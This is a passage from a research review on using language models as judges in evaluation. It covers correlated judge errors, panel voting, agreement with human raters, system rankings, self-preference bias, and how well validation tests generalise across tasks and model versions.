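| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

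All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If they had voted independently, the expected number would have been less than one. That prediction already allows for some items being harder than others, but it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not be what makes an item hard for a model.

Some of the 51 shared errors may not be errors. On average, 35% of people chose the answer that Kohli counts as the panel's mistake, and on 22 of the items no answer got half the votes. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. The effective number was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, where the labels do not depend on a divided vote.

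The comparison with the best single judge understates the benefit of voting, because a researcher needs an answer key to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so voting gained 4.5 percentage points over picking one at random. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they disagreed. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been almost certain to be right.

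People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human raters would count as 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Each label in this estimate is drawn at random from the 100 available, regardless of who gave it, so the estimate misses any habits that individual raters share across items. Still, it suggests that replacing ten people with nine models would reduce the effective number of raters by about 62% on MNLI, 51% on SNLI and 38% on AlphaNLI.

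### When correlated votes look like more data

Correlated errors also affect statistical tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used five small open models, each with two prompts, as ten judges of RewardBench pairs. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

They then treated the preferred answers as one system's and the rejected answers as another's, and repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs. The ten judges gave 1,000 votes on each sample. One test treated these as 1,000 independent observations, while the other treated each pair as one observation. In one category of questions, the first test found a significant difference in 79% of samples and the second in 52%. Counting votes as independent changed the conclusion in 28% of these samples (figures are rounded). The rate was 22% for factual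 questions, but at most 2% for mathematics and for precise instruction following.

The preferred answers were better according to the labels, so the extra significant results were not false. But they implied more certainty than 100 pairs could support, and adding judges does not replace adding pairs. The danger is greater when two systems are equally good. If ten judges' votes then had a correlation of 0.206, the first test would understate the variance by a factor of 2.85 and find a significant difference about 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

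### What mixing models changes

Asking one model repeatedly adds very little information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes by Qwen3 had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes. MiniMax's votes were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71.

Using models from different developers helps more, but how much varies between studies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's study the difference was much smaller, and the three most strongly correlated pairs on MNLI each combined judges from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each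 of the seven developers lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93.

Even a different kind of model may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language models repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

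Hossain and colleagues got more variety by combining strong and weak models. The table shows their results on 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
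| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number had the highest accuracy. Weak judges make many mistakes that other judges don't, which lowers the correlation but doesn't make their votes more useful. Adding the five small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Some or all of that gain may come from breaking ties, because six judges can split 3–3 and Hossain and colleagues count a tie as wrong.

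On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better than the others, at 71.3%. GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% individually, but their majority vote was right on only 68.0% of these pairs, so voting can make a panel less accurate than its average member.

### When models agree with one another but not with people

Counting errors requires a right answer. For matters of opinion, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' consensus with people's. Three people and five models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Raters can verify the requirements of one rubric, task quality. The paper treats the other two, acceptable language and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective, although raters could presumably check some hallucinations.

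Mukherjee and colleagues compare raters using angles. One can picture each rater's list of scores as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows depends on the correlation between the lists. The angle is 0° for a correlation of 1, 60° for a correlation of 0.5 and 90° for no correlation. They measure the angle between each judge's scores and the average of two people's scores, then do the same for the third person. The last row of the table is calculated from the correlation between two people, on the assumption that any two people agree equally well.

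| | Task quality | Acceptable language | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between two people | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correlation between a judge and a person | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Angle for one judge | 60.7° | 75.4° | 73.1° |
| Angle for five judges, averaged | 51.2° | 67.6° | 65.5° |
| Angle for one person | 56.4° | 64.4° | 63.8° |
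| Angle for five people, averaged | 43.5° | 51.5° | 51.0° |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people, so part of what the judges agree on must be something people do not share. Averaging the judges brought them closer to people on every rubric, and on task quality the average of two judges was closer to people than one person was.

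Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that even an unlimited number of such judges would be further away than one person on the subjective rubrics, at 66.5° for language and 64.6° for hallucinations. The hallucination figure is within a degree of the human one, so we can't tell from the data whether a large panel would match one person, but it clearly wouldn't match several. An unlimited panel would be worth about two people on task quality and about one on the other rubrics, by the same calculation as in the last row.

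Agreement between models can look like confirmation even when the models agree poorly with human raters. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, had five models, a non-expert and a professional annotation team label the same items. The non-expert's kappa with the team was only 0.17 and the models' were 0.17 to 0.26, so each model agreed with the team at least as well as the non-expert did. But two leading models from different developers had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, and a researcher who saw only that figure would have far too much confidence in the labels.

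Pairwise verdicts can show the same pattern. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and eight leading models compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When the advertisement had no label, people on average preferred it late in the answer, but seven of the eight models preferred it after the answer ended. A majority vote of all eight models predicted people's choices significantly less well than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that had been trained on such choices.

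### What panels and better voting rules recover

Panels still have advantages over a single judge. The 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every one of its members, even though it counted as fewer than three. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compared a jury of models with three people who rated the relevance of summaries. The jury's rank correlation with the people's average score was 0.70, while the individual raters' ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. This is a good result for the jury because the average includes each person's own scores, which gives the people an advantage.

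A jury of models meant to replace a panel of people should be compared with a second panel of people, because medians and averages are steadier than individual scores. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the jury's median score had a correlation of 0.85 with the median of three people on 200 responses, and pairs of individual people had an average correlation of 0.77. If scores were averaged, a second group of three people would be expected to reach 3 × 0.77 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 0.91. The same calculation for *M-GATE* gives about 0.87 if alpha is treated as a correlation, and its judges reached 0.77 to 0.80. Both juries did well but probably agreed with the human panel less than a second human panel would.

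Researchers can also adjust the vote count for judges that tend to agree. Suppose judges vote 3–2 for A, but the three votes for A come from versions of one model that nearly always agree. Counting those three as one vote gives B a 2–1 win. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate from the votes alone how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. Their simpler model assumes that this tendency is the same whatever the right answer is, and leads to a weighted vote. Their fuller model lets the tendency depend on the right answer, so the pattern of agreement also becomes evidence about which answer is right. They tested both models with ten judges on tasks with two possible labels.

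| Voting rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Simpler model of dependence | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Fuller model of dependence | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

These gains of about 7 to 10 points over the weighted vote are much larger than those Kohli found. In Kohli's test, standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent errors. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but most of the methods tested assume independence. One that used the correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench and lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that Kohli's general claim is too strong. In some cases, the best rule's error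 rate approaches zero as more judges vote, while the error rate of a rule that assumes independence does not.

The practical benefit remains uncertain. The three tasks above do not involve pairwise preferences, and the main results do not include the best single judge. Hossain and colleagues tested two methods that account for shared errors. Across 11 settings involving facts or code, they found no gain over plain majority voting that met their criteria for usefulness. A method that learns only from the votes also cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share, because the votes look the same as they would for a correct answer.

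### One seat and all the seats

The tests by Calderon et al., Omar et al. and He et al. replace one person, or one person's label on each item, and leave the rest of the panel human. A pass is therefore evidence about an AI judge whose errors the other raters can outvote. It does not show what happens when a second AI judge with the same errors replaces another person.

Suppose three people and an AI judge are each right on 80% of pairs, and all four make errors independently. The judge agrees with each person on 68% of pairs, as often as the people agree with one another, so with enough pairs it passes the substitution test. Suppose copies of this judge then replace the three people one at a time.

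| Panel | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Three people | 89.6% |
| Two people and one judge | 89.6% |
| One person and two copies of the judge | 80% |
| Three copies of the judge | 80% |

A three-person panel keeps the full benefit of majority voting when a model replaces one person, but loses all of it when a copy of that model replaces a second, because the two copies always outvote the remaining person. Using different models would usually lose less of the benefit, but how much less depends on how correlated their errors are. Testing each model separately against people does not measure that correlation, so nine models that each pass the test have not been shown to be able to replace nine people together.

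Measuring the panel's agreement after each replacement can even hide the problem. On MultiPref, the set of text preferences discussed earlier, people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.28 and with the GPT-5.6 models at about 0.22. Suppose any two such models agree with each other at 0.60. If alpha is treated as the average over the pairs in a three-rater panel, it is (0.28 + 0.22 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.24 with one model, 0.35 with two, and 0.60 with three. The panel looks more reliable as models replace people, even though the models agree with people no better than before.

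Even when an AI judge replaces only one member of a panel, the result can depend on which people remain. *PADMÉ* (2026) compares all-human and mixed panels of three on pairs of recorded runs by AI agents. Two human raters agreed on between 56% and 81% of the pairs of runs, depending on which two were compared.

A team that wants to replace a whole panel of people with models should test the models as a panel. If an answer key exists, the team can compare the accuracy of the models' majority vote with that of the human majority vote. If there is no key, it needs two groups of people to rate the same pairs. It then checks whether the models' majority matches the first group's majority about as often as the second group's majority does. With panels of three, this takes six human verdicts per pair. A team that can't afford that could still replace one of the three people with a judge that has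 passed the substitution test, which saves a third of the human verdicts.

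## From agreement on single pairs to conclusions about systems

Teams usually add up an AI judge's verdicts over many pairs to find out which system is better. The accuracy of the result depends less on how often the judge disagrees with people than on whether its errors favour one system.

### When errors cancel

Suppose people prefer system A on a share w of pairs, and the judge agrees with them with probability q, whichever system they prefer. The earlier formula for the win rate that a judge reports then simplifies to

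observed = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(w − 1/2)

If people prefer A on 60% of pairs and q is 0.75, the judge picks A on 55%. A's lead falls from 20 percentage points to 10, but A still comes out ahead, as it would with any q above 0.5.

A smaller lead takes more pairs to detect. With 400 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so 60% is four standard errors from an even split and 55% is two. A judge with a q of 0.75 needs about four times as many pairs as people would for the same confidence, and one with a q of 0.6 needs 25 times as many. The defenders' best argument for modest judges is that these extra verdicts cost little when they come from a model. On a task where people agree on 95% of pairs, a judge that matches them on 75% could still rank systems correctly, even though it would fail any reasonable substitution test.

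*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for judges that mark single answers as right or wrong. Given enough data, even a weak judge recovers the true ranking if its error rates are the same for every system and it is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. The guarantee does not hold for scales with three or more levels. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3, and its only mistake is giving a 3 to half the answers that deserve a 2. System X's answers all deserve a 2, while 40% of system Y's deserve a 1 and 60% deserve a 3. Y's true average is 2.2 and X's is 2.0, but the judge gives Y an average of 2.2 and X an average of 2.5, reversing their ranking even though it applies the same rule to both.

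### How well judges rank systems in practice

Some of the evidence comes from search engines, which researchers rank by how many relevant documents each one finds. To test whether language models could label the documents, *NormasTCU* (2026) ranked 15 search systems with labels from people and from models. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. On one common measure of search quality, tau between the models' rankings and the reference ranking was 0.79 to 0.87, so about 7 to 11 of the 105 pairs were out of order, even though the models disagreed with the reference on many individual documents. Ranking by one human annotator's labels moved the third-best system to ninth.

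*LLMEval-Fair* (2025) had three models from different developers score the same 1,300 samples. Their rankings of the evaluated systems correlated at 0.847 or higher, and the study found no sign that judges favoured their own developer's models.

Even a trivial method can reach a high rank correlation, though. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) combined 256 human labels with automatic ones and included a baseline that called every remaining document irrelevant. The baseline's agreement with people was worse than chance (alpha of −0.34), yet its ranking of systems correlated at 0.70 with the human ranking. Researchers should therefore compare a judge's rank correlation with that of a trivial method on the same data.

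The most direct recent test on pairwise verdicts is less favourable to the defenders. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in both orders. The comparisons covered nine systems, with one user's vote on each comparison. Han and Kim had predicted that agreement on single comparisons would be low but that the median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8. Agreement was low, but the median tau was only 0.67. The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs of systems on which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner.

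| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Tau with human ranking | System pairs out of order, of 36 | Correct among judge's significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

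The results for Flash-Lite and Haiku support the defenders' view. Their kappas look poor, partly because a single user's vote is noisy, but that noise and most of the judges' errors average out over a hundred votes. Twenty-five verdicts from either model reliably reproduced the human result on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs required 50 or more human votes.

The other three judges, Opus, Sonnet and Luna, failed to reach the human result on 8, 6 and 16 of the pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Some of these pairs might need more verdicts, but on others the judge picked the wrong winner more than half the time, so more verdicts would only confirm the error.

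Checking one judge with another did not solve this. Luna and Haiku both found the same significant winner in eight of the 23 pairs and were right on seven, but they left the other 15 undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong on one. A researcher without human votes could not have told which two judges to trust.

Nine systems is a small sample, and Han and Kim found that errors scattered at random could have produced any of the five tau values. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. Opus and Sonnet may have had low agreement with Arena's users because they gave correctness more weight, so that low agreement does not mean they were wrong about quality.

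Human rankings can also be fragile. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the human votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on people.

### When errors do not cancel

If the judge's accuracy is q_A where people prefer A and q_B where they prefer B, the same formula becomes

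observed = 1/2 + (q_A + q_B − 1)(w − 1/2) + (q_A − q_B)/2

The middle term is the shrunken lead described earlier. The last term is a bias that remains even when the systems are equally good, and it vanishes only if the two accuracies are equal.

Suppose q_A is 0.72 and q_B is 0.78, and people prefer A on 52% of pairs. The judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs but picks A on only 48%. This result would look like a draw with 400 pairs, but with 10,000 it would be a highly significant win for the wrong system. The judge in the earlier example, which turned a 45% win rate into 54%, had a more severe form of the same fault.

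The bias matters most when systems are close. A 6-point difference between q_A and q_B moves the win rate by about 3 points, which cannot reverse a 70–30 result from human raters but often will reverse a 52–48 one. Developers who test small product changes mostly see close results.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that, in search, some simple labelling rules agreed poorly with human labels but still ranked the systems with a tau above 0.85. Another rule labelled documents by their BM25 score, a standard measure of how well a document's words match a query. This rule gave the most credit to documents that BM25-like systems retrieve, and its tau was negative, meaning that it put more pairs of systems in the wrong order than in the right one.

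### Judges that favour related systems

An AI judge may resemble one of the systems it compares. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects measured accuracy in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to a second set. They treated one model, the judge, as the answer key and marked the others against it. For each judge, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

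This is because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when it would have got the question wrong itself. On the first set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the hypothetical example below, the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. When the judge and a system are both wrong, they give the same answer 90% of the time for System A, which is related to the judge, and 60% of the time for System B, which is not.

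| Questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and system both right | 70 | 70 |
| Only the judge right | 10 | 10 |
| Only the system right | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 18 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 4 |
| True score | 70 | 80 |
| Score from the judge | 88 | 76 |

System B is better than system A by 10 points, but the judge puts A ahead by 12. Pairwise verdicts may be less distorted than this, because a judge that compares two answers may catch mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues advise measuring the judge's error against correct answers, separately for each combination of judge and system.

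Studies of pairwise verdicts also find that judges favour their own developer's systems, though not always. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that models preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. In Han and Kim's data, Opus gave Anthropic's systems a win rate 10 points higher than users did, and Flash-Lite gave Google's systems one 16 points higher. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, gave Anthropic's systems a win rate 10 points lower than users did. OpenAI's Luna gave them one 25 points higher and showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems. Barring judges from rating their own developer's systems would therefore have removed some of the bias, but not Luna's, which was the largest. All five judges rated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than users did.

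These gaps do not prove that a judge recognizes its own writing. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may simply find the question too hard, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge was less likely to pick it. On average, uncertainty of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in their reproductions of four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to reading questions an average probability of 33.5%, but gave other models' wrong answers an even higher one. Some real favouritism remained. Gemma 2 9B was 23 points more likely to choose its own inferior answers than comparable ones by other models.

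A judge that doesn't favour its own answers can still distort a ranking almost as much as one that does. When a judge compares its own answers with a rival's, the pairs the rival deserves to win are mostly on questions the judge got wrong, and its verdicts on those are closer to guesses. Its accuracy might be 95% when its own answer is better and 65% when the rival's is. By the formula above, the judge would then pick its own answers in 65% of pairs even if the two systems were equally good.

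### Intransitive verdicts and the choice of baseline

A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking fits all three verdicts. This can happen when the judge changes its criterion from one pair to the next, for example by choosing A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for detail.

Many benchmarks save money by comparing every system with one fixed baseline. If the baseline is one of 20 systems, ranking them takes 19 pairings instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. The ranking is reliable only if a system that does better against the baseline would also do better against the other systems.

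Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 20 models and the questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a fixed baseline. For groups of three models, they counted the questions on which the verdicts were intransitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the rate was 4% when the models differed widely in quality and 8% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% regardless of the differences in quality. Much of the intransitivity came from the order of the answers. On over 96% of questions, swapping the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons. But GPT-4-Turbo gave some intransitive verdicts even on questions where order made no difference.

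With GPT-4-Turbo judging each pair in both orders, cycles of three models beating one another disappeared when the results were averaged over all the questions. The win rates were still inconsistent enough to change rankings. Against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o won 68% and an earlier GPT-4 model won 67%. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o again won 68%, but the earlier model won 72%. Which of the two ranked higher therefore depended on the baseline, although they tied at 50% when compared directly.

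Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because one swap between close neighbours changes two positions. Comparing every model with every other raised tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, after controlling for answer length in both cases. That puts about four more of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as the human ranking. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with a few opponents of similar strength, and it did nearly as well as the full one. People's preferences can be intransitive too, so the choice of baseline could still affect the ranking even if the judge imitated human raters perfectly.

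### Four levels of validity

A team that changes its chatbot's instructions usually wants users to get their problems solved or to keep using the product, not just a better score. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when a team may release such a change because its score on an automatic evaluation improved, without running an A/B test. In an A/B test, some randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid.

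| Level | What the claim says | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | The judge labels an answer as people would | Agreement with human labels |
| Ranking of systems | The judge orders different models as people would | Comparison with a human ranking |
| Unit | Within an experiment, the version affects a user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Effect of a change | Changes that raise the score also improve the outcome | Past changes with both effects measured |

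Only the last claim justifies releasing a change on the judge's word. Substitution tests address the top row.

Medicine has long faced the same problem, because trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, a quick result such as blood pressure that stands in for a slow one such as survival. In *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) show how a good surrogate can mislead, using invented figures for a drug that treats irregular heartbeat. In 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a regular rhythm from 2% to 99%, but rhythm barely affects their survival. In the other 30%, survival depends almost entirely on rhythm, and the drug lowers the chance of a regular rhythm from 98% to 79%. On average, the drug improves rhythm by 62 percentage points, and a regular rhythm improves survival by 30 points. Yet the drug lowers survival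 by 5 points, because it makes a regular rhythm less likely in the patients whose survival depends on it.

A new version of a chatbot could do the same. It might write much better answers to casual questions and slightly worse ones to urgent questions, where a bad answer makes people leave. Even if the judge labeled every answer exactly as people would, its labels could show a clear improvement while the product lost users. This is because labels on single outputs measure how good each answer is, but not how much it matters to the person who receives it.

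A score that ranks different models correctly won't necessarily rank small changes correctly either. Suppose there are ten weak models and ten strong ones. The strong ones have higher scores and happier users, but within each group the score is unrelated to user happiness. Schultzberg gives figures for such a case, in which the score explains 81% of the variation in outcomes across both groups together and none within either. Comparing very different chatbots is like comparing models from different groups, and revising one chatbot's instructions is like comparing models within a group.

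The unit level is the least intuitive. Schultzberg proves that the unit-level claim and prediction across experiments can each hold without the other. Suppose longer answers always get higher scores, and they bring users back to a homework assistant but drive them away from a customer-service bot. In each product's experiment, the score can fully account for the difference between versions, so the unit-level claim holds. But over many experiments on both products, a higher score is as likely to mean harm as benefit. Now suppose instead that every change makes answers clearer and the app faster in the same proportion. The gain in score would predict the gain in users perfectly, even if users stayed only for the speed and their individual scores did nothing to explain why they stayed.

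The judge's errors can also shrink or reverse a measured improvement. In Schultzberg's example, a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate on the old and new versions, a true improvement of 2.0 percentage points shows up as 1.7. If it passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the same improvement shows up as a loss of 0.25 points.

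### The test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on a public archive of experiments by Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. After exclusions, 183 experiments remained, each with one change of headline. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how clearly the headline told readers what they would get.

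About 93% of the variation in the effects on the judge's rating and 74% of the variation in the effects on clicks reflected real differences between headlines rather than noise. Even after correcting for noise, the change in the judge's rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. For an editor to be 90% sure that a new headline would get more clicks, the rating would have had to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

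This is weak evidence about how well AI judges predict what users do. The judge rated clarity, and a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks because it is unclear. Schultzberg chose this mismatch deliberately and says that a judge instructed to predict clicks might do better. The result does show why a substitution test would not have helped. GPT-4o-mini could have passed the test by rating clarity just as people do, even if people's ratings predicted clicks no better than its own.

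### What each conclusion requires

To act on single verdicts, a team needs evidence from single verdicts, and a substitution test supplies it within the limits already described.

To conclude from an AI judge's verdicts that one system beats another, researchers need to know that the judge's errors are balanced between those two systems. Suppose the judge is right on 72% of the pairs where humans prefer one system and 78% of the pairs where they prefer the other. If the systems are evenly matched, it takes about 830 human-labelled pairs for that difference to reach two standard errors. With that many labels, correcting the judge's win rate is usually better than testing whether it needs correction. If the judge shows a lead of 20 points, a much smaller sample may be enough to rule out a bias that large.

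For a ranking of many systems, the human labels should cover every system, including any that share a developer with the judge, and each system should face several opponents. Labels from a second group of people would show how closely two human rankings match. Until those labels exist, the judge's ranking is provisional. Arena treats its own automatic scores the same way, offering them as calibrated ratings for new models while human votes accumulate (*Introducing AutoEval to the Arena leaderboards*, Arena, 2026).

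To release a change because the judge's score rose, a team needs a record of how similar past changes affected both the score and users. With only one or two past changes, the team can't tell a stable relationship from luck. In Schultzberg's simulations, the score explained 60% of the variation in outcomes, and the team accepted that 5% of released changes might not help. The actual share of released changes that didn't help exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulations with 100 past changes on record, and in 6% of those with 400. Few teams have run that many A/B tests on one kind of change, and those that haven't should test the new version on users.

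## Whether a pass holds for other tasks, outputs and judge versions

Researchers run a substitution test on a small sample so that they can use the judge on everything else. Calderon and colleagues say that after a pass on 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, researchers can "confidently rely" on the judge's labels. Critics reply that the remaining items are rarely the same kind of material as the sample. *PromptOps* (2026), which presents a method for keeping judges' prompts up to date, warns that strong agreement on a fixed benchmark may not last once the judge is in use.

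The defenders and critics have different uses in mind. A researcher with 10,000 pairs of answers can draw 100 at random for the test, then have the same judge rate the other 9,900. The defenders are right about this case, because the test pairs represent the rest. The critics are thinking of a team that keeps using the judge for months, while users ask new questions, developers release new chatbots and the judge's provider updates the model.

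### What the statistical guarantee covers

Omar and colleagues prove that if a judge lowers the panel's agreement by the margin or more, AltRA-Test will pass it in at most about 5% of large samples. The proof covers items from the same source as the test items, labels from the same pool of raters, and one model with one prompt. A hundred items are often enough to limit false passes under these conditions, but they provide little evidence about kinds of items that were rare in the sample.

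Suppose people agree with one another on 75% of pairs, whatever the length of the answers. A judge agrees with them on 78% of pairs of short answers but only 60% of pairs of long ones. If nine tenths of the test pairs are short, the judge agrees with people on about 76% overall and looks slightly better than a human rater. If four fifths of the pairs are later long, the same judge's agreement falls to about 64%, which is 11 points below the human figure. An original test of 100 pairs would not have revealed the weakness, because its 10 long pairs give an agreement rate with a standard error of about 15 points.

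*PromptOps* calls this kind of loss "judge drift". (Other researchers use the same term for a change in the judge itself.)

Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many the judge passes. With five domains and three raters in each, the researcher makes 15 comparisons and has to correct for all of them together. This lowers the highest p-value that can count as a rejection from 0.027 to 0.015, so passing requires more items in each domain or a better judge.

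They acknowledge that testing hundreds of domains may be impractical, and suggest testing a representative selection. But even if a judge passes in all of 10 randomly chosen domains and every result is correct, it could still be unsuitable in up to about a quarter of all domains, at 95% confidence.

A judge's accuracy can vary with the language of the text. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same exam questions in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models did little better than guessing. When the two answers were in different languages and the question was in English, most models favoured the English answer. The study measured accuracy and did not include a substitution test, but given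 these results, a judge that passes on English pairs could fail on Swahili ones.

Judges trained on older chatbots' answers can have similar problems with new chatbots. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on current models' answers had difficulty judging newer models' answers but relatively little trouble with older models' answers. All the judges also did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data.

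### A judge that passed on human work and failed on model work

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 45 selected solutions to 15 German law exam problems. Each problem had one solution by a person working unaided, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing its origin, and the problem's creator also graded it. The judges and reviewers gave scores out of 100 on a detailed rubric, so the study did not test pairwise verdicts.

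The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, passed the leave-one-out test against the creator's grades on the 30 human-written solutions. Its winning rate, the share of reviewers it beat after allowing for the margin, was 0.60 on those solutions and zero on the 15 model-written ones. The results were the same when the standard was the other reviewers' grades instead of the creator's. The table gives those results for all six judges, and shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the reviewers' average.

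| Judge | Winning rate, human-written | Winning rate, model-written | Points above reviewers, human-written | Points above reviewers, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
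| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.7 | 16.7 |

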